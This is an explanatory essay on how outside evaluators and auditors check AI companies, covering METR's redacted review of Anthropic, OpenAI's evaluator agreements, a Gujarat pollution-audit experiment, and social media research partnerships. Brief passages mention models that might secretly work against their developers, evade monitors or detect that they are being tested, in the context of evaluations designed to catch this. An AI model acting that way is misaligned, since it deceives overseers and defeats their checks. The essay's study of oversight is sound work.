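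Most people will have heard only the central figure. Scripps News opened *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

### What Anthropic removed

The published index scores are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's judgment of "about twice" had to draw on other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

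Bot Mutiny lists the missing material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are especially important because readers need to know what might slow the speedup to judge whether it will continue.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, including whether any finding depended significantly on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

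Readers of the November report therefore know roughly what is missing, which they could not have known if Anthropic had been able to hide the redactions too. But they cannot tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. This is a serious gap because METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

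Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this and a conflict of interest of its own. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

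The access was most useful for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece published on the same day. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of its research. In the private version, which METR had read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

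METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That judgment is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline figure, because a finding of acceleration did not embarrass Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about AI-driven acceleration since September. In the companion review, METR criticized a sentence that Anthropic had chosen to publish, which only someone who had seen both versions could have done.

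### Deep access or public evidence

In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and on October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company did not keep a veto over their conclusions.

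Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

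Closing that gap would be valuable, as the August report showed, but it would leave the gap between the evaluators and everyone else. The public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Knowles and Richards similarly wanted people to trust qualified auditors, but those auditors would have been backed by law.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this point soon after the pledge. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. He argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism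 of the February and August reports is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic was free to ignore the criticism.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the best-developed case for publishing the evidence. Cotra, a METR employee who co-led the Frontier Risk Report, wrote it in a personal capacity. She thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more of the missing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

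Cotra expects publication to help companies first of all. Legal and social barriers make it hard for researchers to share details privately with a competitor, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public papers and reports. Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust METR to be honest about what it saw, but they would not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

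She accepts that limited time and companies' intellectual property prevent evaluators from publishing everything. For example, METR did not release the prompts or code from its investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. But she thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as she could, which is not true of the November assessment of Anthropic.

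Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than it first appears when the evidence is about safety methods. If one company finds a better way to monitor its models, everyone is safer when its competitors copy it. Evidence about acceleration is a harder case, because the details that would show whether research at Anthropic has sped up, such as which methods brought the largest gains, could also help another company go faster. Someone who fears rapid AI progress therefore has some reason to want those details kept secret. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep them secret, and outsiders cannot tell from the report which reason was behind any particular cut.

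Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating Anthropic's models. Secrecy makes evaluations hard to repeat, because another laboratory cannot rerun an analysis of data it has never seen.

Others can check secret evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members of Congress do not compete with Anthropic and could have their own experts examine what METR saw. A second evaluator with the same access could provide a similar check if it reached its conclusions independently.

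### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Anthropic's pledge on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, all four can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. They can also talk to the staff responsible.

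Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not tried it when used inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because an absence of known attempts is reassuring only if monitors would have caught them.

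Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

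A stricter rule covers conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or speak carelessly. But some facts about a company aren't recorded anywhere. If an engineer mentions that her team rushed a safety test before a deadline, Apollo may have no other source, and OpenAI would decide whether the public hears about it. Readers might learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was. METR's report on Anthropic, by contrast, included remarks from unnamed researchers, including the one who credited hiring for much of the speedup.

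METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities and examine saved models and monitoring records, within limits agreed with OpenAI. Finding no misbehavior in this run would not rule it out in OpenAI's other training.

Goodfire's role is further from public scrutiny. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check in the same sense as Apollo's.

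Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners and notes that the company let them in voluntarily, but says the terms do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI said it was fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It did not mention the stronger pledge. Former safety researchers at OpenAI called the conditions unacceptable, and other critics objected to the limits on access. An employee who notices something odd in one training run can usually look at another, but an assessor with selected access has to ask first, and in asking she reveals to the company what she suspects.

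### What evaluators had asked for

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Other signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run organizations that might supply the embedded evaluators, and one works at METR. These signatories have an interest in more access and steadier funding for evaluators, although the letter's terms would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

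The letter's first request is that evaluators be independent. An evaluator should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on its findings. METR came close to this standard in its unpaid work on the acceleration report, where it controlled its methods and conclusions, but not in its September evaluation, which Anthropic could edit. Goodfire would have trouble meeting the standard if its work for OpenAI is essentially a commercial service.

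Both companies have partly met the second condition, which is to bring in several organizations with different expertise. The letter also calls for evaluators to be able to report where they disagree with one another and with company staff. Four assessors at OpenAI each study a different question, so they will have few chances to disagree with one another.

Current practice falls furthest short of the letter in its conditions on publication. The signatories would let a company redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. In November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Apollo bars redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable, which is closer to the letter, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion.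 The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered contact with company boards, so that directors could hear a warning even when the public cannot.

The letter says evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They should be able to use the same systems as the senior staff who assess risks, and to speak candidly with employees one on one. Anthropic has promised METR's embedded team something like this. OpenAI's selected access falls well short of it, and the rule on employees' statements makes candid conversations less useful to the public even if they take place.

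The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an evaluator reaches an unwelcome conclusion. METR said in its November report that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Apollo's right to explain a redaction has the same weakness, because each use may make OpenAI less willing to sign another agreement after the four months end. The signatories wanted conditions like theirs to be standardized and enforced, and they described embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

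## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Most financial auditors and credit rating agencies do, and the companies that hire them can also replace them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement distorts auditors' reports and what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

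Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes seemingly strict rules. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. Yet a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, and factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

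Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to test a new arrangement. Of all 473 factories in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit, they randomly chose 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. For the first group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

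Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the factories under the old arrangement, to find out how many of the audit reports there were false. The auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so a large and consistent gap between the two sets of readings was evidence of false reporting.

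The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If factories had cleaned up just enough to pass, the colleges would have found the same cluster below the limit.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New arrangement |
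|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of all passing readings that were false (at least) | 34% | 8% |

The last row is calculated from the study's averages. Under the old arrangement, about 56% of readings were actually within the limit, but auditors reported that about 85% were. At least 29 of every 85 passing readings, or about a third, were therefore false.

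Duflo and colleagues found that when an audit firm worked under both arrangements at once, it reported more truthfully on the factories that had not hired it. Letting factories hire their own auditors had therefore given even ordinary firms a reason to lie, besides attracting dishonest people.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new arrangement were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories.

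The researchers introduced random assignment, the pool, the repeat checks and the higher pay together, so the experiment cannot show which contributed most to the result. They argue that each part needs the others, because a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if lenient auditors kept getting hired. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so they did not test what happens when the factories have to fund it. In both groups, about three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year.

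### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises in AI, since a company that picks its own evaluator can drop a harsh one. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could likewise try another rating agency if one didn't give its securities a top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

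The remedy is harder to copy for AI, mainly because pollution has an agreed measure. Two competent teams who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developers, so two honest evaluators may choose different tests and reach different conclusions. A regulator could not base their pay on accuracy, because it would have no reliable figure to check their results against. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and 42 audit firms in the first year of the study. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model, and a lottery among them might pick one that lacks the right expertise.

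Repeat checks could still work for the parts of AI evaluation that resemble a dust reading, such as whether a model can complete a particular hacking task. For the rest, a regulator could plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, a practice borrowed from tests of forensic laboratories. An AI evaluator might receive a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in rare situations. One miss would not prove the evaluator dishonest, but a series of such trials would show how often it finds problems of that kind, which would help the public judge how far to trust its clean reports.

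Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An AI company that knows when evaluators are coming can prepare too, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City already requires private employers to have the AI tools they use for hiring and promotion decisions audited. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, these employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Those who don't can be fined.

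Unlike many AI risks, this one has an agreed measure, the "impact ratio". To calculate it, an auditor divides the share of one group that the tool selects by the share of the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. An old rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

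Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that no audit is due because a manager makes the final decision. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

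The city's own inspectors were not much better at finding violations. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, which is when an inspector is most needed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's compliance reviews and handling of complaints. He made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most.

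The comptroller checked the department's work, roughly as the engineering colleges checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. Without his review, the city's record of a single violation could have been mistaken for evidence that employers were complying. But under his recommendations, employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them, unless the city also finds a way to check those decisions. One remedy would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, which would at least give inspectors a statement to check.

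### Licenses for verifiers

Several states have passed laws on who may check AI systems, often calling these checkers "independent verification organizations." Kalkar and colleagues compared these laws, and the bills that might follow them, as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Must companies get an audit? | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | State Government Operations Agency |
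| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No body named |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, a pilot with up to five verifiers | State Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Outlines audits of frontier models twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
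| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

California has enacted a law under which the state will approve verifiers, but no company has to hire one. An Illinois law will require large developers to get an audit. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names nobody to license them. A second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether verification organizations would be useful.

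In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for verification and passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. That could attract companies that would otherwise stay away, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. A lot therefore depends on how carefully the state chooses its five verifiers and sets the standards they apply.

At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. A careless verifier might lose its license, but people harmed by its mistakes would have little legal recourse against it. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Congress has passed neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) listed a revised FRONTIER Act among three major proposals, none of them law.

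Kalkar and colleagues list no scheme in which a common fund pays the auditor, and their comparison includes no rules on what auditors must publish. Illinois's requirement of financial independence may help, depending largely on how the state interprets it. In Gujarat, the auditors were separate businesses from the factories they audited, but they still had to please those factories to be hired again.

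Whoever writes the audit criteria has some of the same power as whoever chooses the auditor. Illinois's law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Kalkar and colleagues think this focus leaves out more common harms at work or in public services. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under that bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even a completely independent auditor under such a law might never check whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants.

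### Anthropic pays Accenture

While legislators work out who should pay, Anthropic is paying an evaluator itself. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

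Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem with funding its own evaluator. The company said the money should come from a pool or from governments, but that it would pay directly because neither source existed.

The fee is only part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, built around Claude, along with Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its letter, published the same day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

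Anthropic set a looser test in October, when it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, so it could probably do without this contract. But it also sells its clients services built on Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt those sales. This conflict could remain even if a pool paid the fee.

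There is a case for using Accenture anyway. It knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice, which a small nonprofit may not, and few evaluators could put $1 billion into the work. Its findings could be valuable to Anthropic's engineers even if outsiders discount its reassurances. Even so, Kalkar and colleagues want AI verifiers to give up advisory work for the companies they verify. They note that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

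### Paying from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay for verification in advance without letting them choose the verifier. One body would decide which organizations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees on a sliding scale, then assign and pay a qualified verifier for each job. Neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern the fund. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto that work. This reserve is the closest match to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

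There are good precedents for charging companies for oversight. American drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors. But public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so there is little precedent for the more important half of the proposal, which is to have someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor.

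A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but easier for companies to abandon. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on the company to add more when the trust runs low.

Even a compulsory fund would move some of the risk of capture to its administrator. A company that could no longer choose its verifier would have a reason to influence whoever did. Choosing at random among qualified verifiers, as in Gujarat, would leave the administrator fewer decisions for a company to influence, but it would not help much if all the candidates thought alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. They also have an interest in the fund themselves, since they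 belong to organizations in the evaluation business, which could receive some of its money.

A verifier with secure funding can still be denied the information it needs. When Michigan's state auditors examined an algorithm at the unemployment insurance agency, the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide complete and timely records, even though the auditors worked for the state and owed the developer nothing. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle such disputes, with the power to order disclosure. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result of an evaluation, so that a company can't pass by withholding records.

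The company and the body that oversees verifiers would receive the full report. The public would see only a statement of what the verifier had examined, its overall conclusion and the limits of the work. The public would therefore depend on the oversight body to notice if the evidence did not support the conclusion.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers of a short public statement need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's claims and considers risks across the whole organization, including risks from models that the company uses only internally.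 Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. An auditor could rule out being deceived by the company in some important way only at level 4, so an honest, competent level 1 or 2 audit can still reach the wrong conclusion because the company lied. Publishing an audit's level would make that limit visible and make it harder for a company to present a brief test of one model as an examination of its safety as a whole.

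The level describes how deeply the auditor looked but not who hired the auditor. An evaluator that also sells the company's products could conduct a deeper audit (level 2) than one with no ties to the company, which might get only enough access for level 1. Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. People who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new role. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but no level requires one.

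They would also have audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as when the company changes the model or its safeguards. Gujarat's auditors could return to the same chimney each season, but Illinois's yearly audits will cover companies that may release several new models between reports.

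## Researchers studying social media algorithms

Unlike auditors, who usually work through questions set by a client or a law, academic researchers can choose their own. Many have spent years trying to study the AI systems that rank posts for billions of people on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. These systems predict which posts each user is likely to watch, click or share, and put those near the top.

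Each user sees only their own feed, so nobody outside the company can tell what the algorithm shows everyone else. Companies also keep changing their algorithms. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that researchers know little about whether a decade of such changes affected how much news people saw. To find out, they have mostly needed data that the company holds and can stop sharing.

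### Social Science One

In April 2018, weeks after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, two American professors announced a safer way for academics to get such data. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) puts a third party between the company and the researchers. A commission of senior academics would see confidential information at Facebook, promise to keep it secret and give up the right to publish research based on it. The commission would identify data that could answer useful questions, and other academics would then apply for that data and publish what they found.

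A company is reluctant to let the same person learn its secrets and publish freely, so the Social Science One project let some people learn Facebook's secrets and others publish freely. Facebook could not approve or block papers, and seven nonprofit foundations with differing political outlooks funded the research.

King and Persily had expected Facebook to hand over the data in about two months, but the full dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the announcement. By then some of the foundations had threatened to pull out. The Charles Koch Foundation, one of the seven funders, reports in *Scholars access 38 million URL social media dataset* that the dataset contains figures on 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, drawn from about a billion gigabytes of raw data.

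To protect users, Facebook used a method called differential privacy, which adds random noise to each figure so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. How much the noise affects research depends on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it typically shifts a count of clicks by about 40 in either direction. A link with 50,000 clicks is hardly affected, but a link that 20 older women in one state clicked might appear to have 60 clicks, or minus 20. If a researcher adds up 10,000 such links, most of the noise cancels out. The true total is 200,000, and the typical error is 40 × √10,000, or 4,000, which is 2% of the total. The noise therefore ruined some studies of small groups and rare links but left many broader ones possible, and researchers could allow for it because Facebook had disclosed it.

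In September 2021, researchers learned of a worse problem: the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect. Facebook admitted this after Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that the company had recently published. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologized.

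Averaging cannot correct an omission like this. If half of users were politically active and each saw 100 links to unreliable sites, while the other half each saw 20, the true average would be 60, but the dataset would show 100. By then, researchers had worked with the data for about 19 months. The commission that was supposed to understand Facebook from the inside had not caught the error, and Giglietto caught it only because he could compare the data with a second, public source.

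In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) thought a third party was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but doubted that it suited every kind of data. The long delay supports their doubt, since counts of what people do with public posts, for instance, should not need two years of negotiation.

### Independence by permission

Facebook's next project, on the 2020 US election, gave academics a much closer view. Seventeen of them worked with the company's researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, King and Persily recommended two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who then recruited the others.

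Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid for the research but not for the academics' time. Meta and the academics designed the studies together and registered their plans in advance. Meta staff handled the raw data and ran the experiments, while the academics had final say over the analysis and the text of the papers. Courthouse News reports that one of the papers had 12 co-authors from Meta, and that the company had no right to approve it before publication.

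The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023), replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

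Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Academics who produced the studies disagreed with this reading, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. An experiment that changes some people's feeds for a few weeks or months can't show how years of the algorithm have affected a whole country, including the politicians and newspapers that compete for attention on the platforms. A newer paper from the collaboration, which found that few users saw much from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, may well lead to the same dispute. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns that technology companies may use the finding to clear themselves.

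As the project's observer, the political communication scholar Michael Wagner followed the work throughout and published his own assessment in *Science*. He found the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, and judged that Meta had mostly kept its promises, but he did not want others to copy the arrangement. He called it "independence by permission", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics were independent because Meta allowed it, and Meta could refuse next time.

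Wagner also saw Meta influence the work without changing any result. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. One could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. Even with a promise of editorial freedom, outsiders could not ask for data they did not know existed.

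### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

More than a year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the study of the newest-first feed had not accounted for a series of emergency changes to Facebook's ranking. Facebook made these temporary changes after the election, while the experiment was still running, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

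The emergency changes matter because the experiment compared people who had the newest-first feed with people who had what readers took to be Facebook's usual ranking. In an invented example, untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of what people see under the algorithm, the emergency changes cut this to 2%, and the newest-first feed shows 3%. The algorithm then looks better than the newest-first feed during the experiment but is worse for the rest of the year. A reader of the original paper could easily have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, which the study cannot support.

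*Science* published the criticism with a reply from Guess and colleagues (UMass Amherst, 2024). The original measurements still describe what participants saw in those months, but the criticism limits how far anyone can apply them to other times. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the two feeds did differ in many ways and participants' views still barely changed.

Bagchi and colleagues did not show that Meta made the changes to look good, and the violence that followed the election suggests that it had a better reason. But they noticed a general weakness in such studies. As University College Dublin explains, researchers register their plans in advance, so a company knows what they will measure, and no rule requires it to announce changes to its algorithm. A company that wanted to look good could adjust the feed during the study. Bagchi and colleagues cited a select committee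 of the US House of Representatives for information on the emergency changes. Congress can compel a company to hand over documents, which no academic partner can do.

In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the project the best work of its kind, but thinks platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat such experiments or know how long the results hold. He wants regulators to make companies measure and disclose the effects of their own platforms. That would produce evidence sooner, but someone else would still have to check it, because the companies have the most to lose from the findings.

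### The end of CrowdTangle

People without a partnership could once use CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Reporters used it to find false stories while they were still spreading. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, although many research and civil society groups had asked it to wait. The company had already blocked New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected ads from volunteers' browsers.

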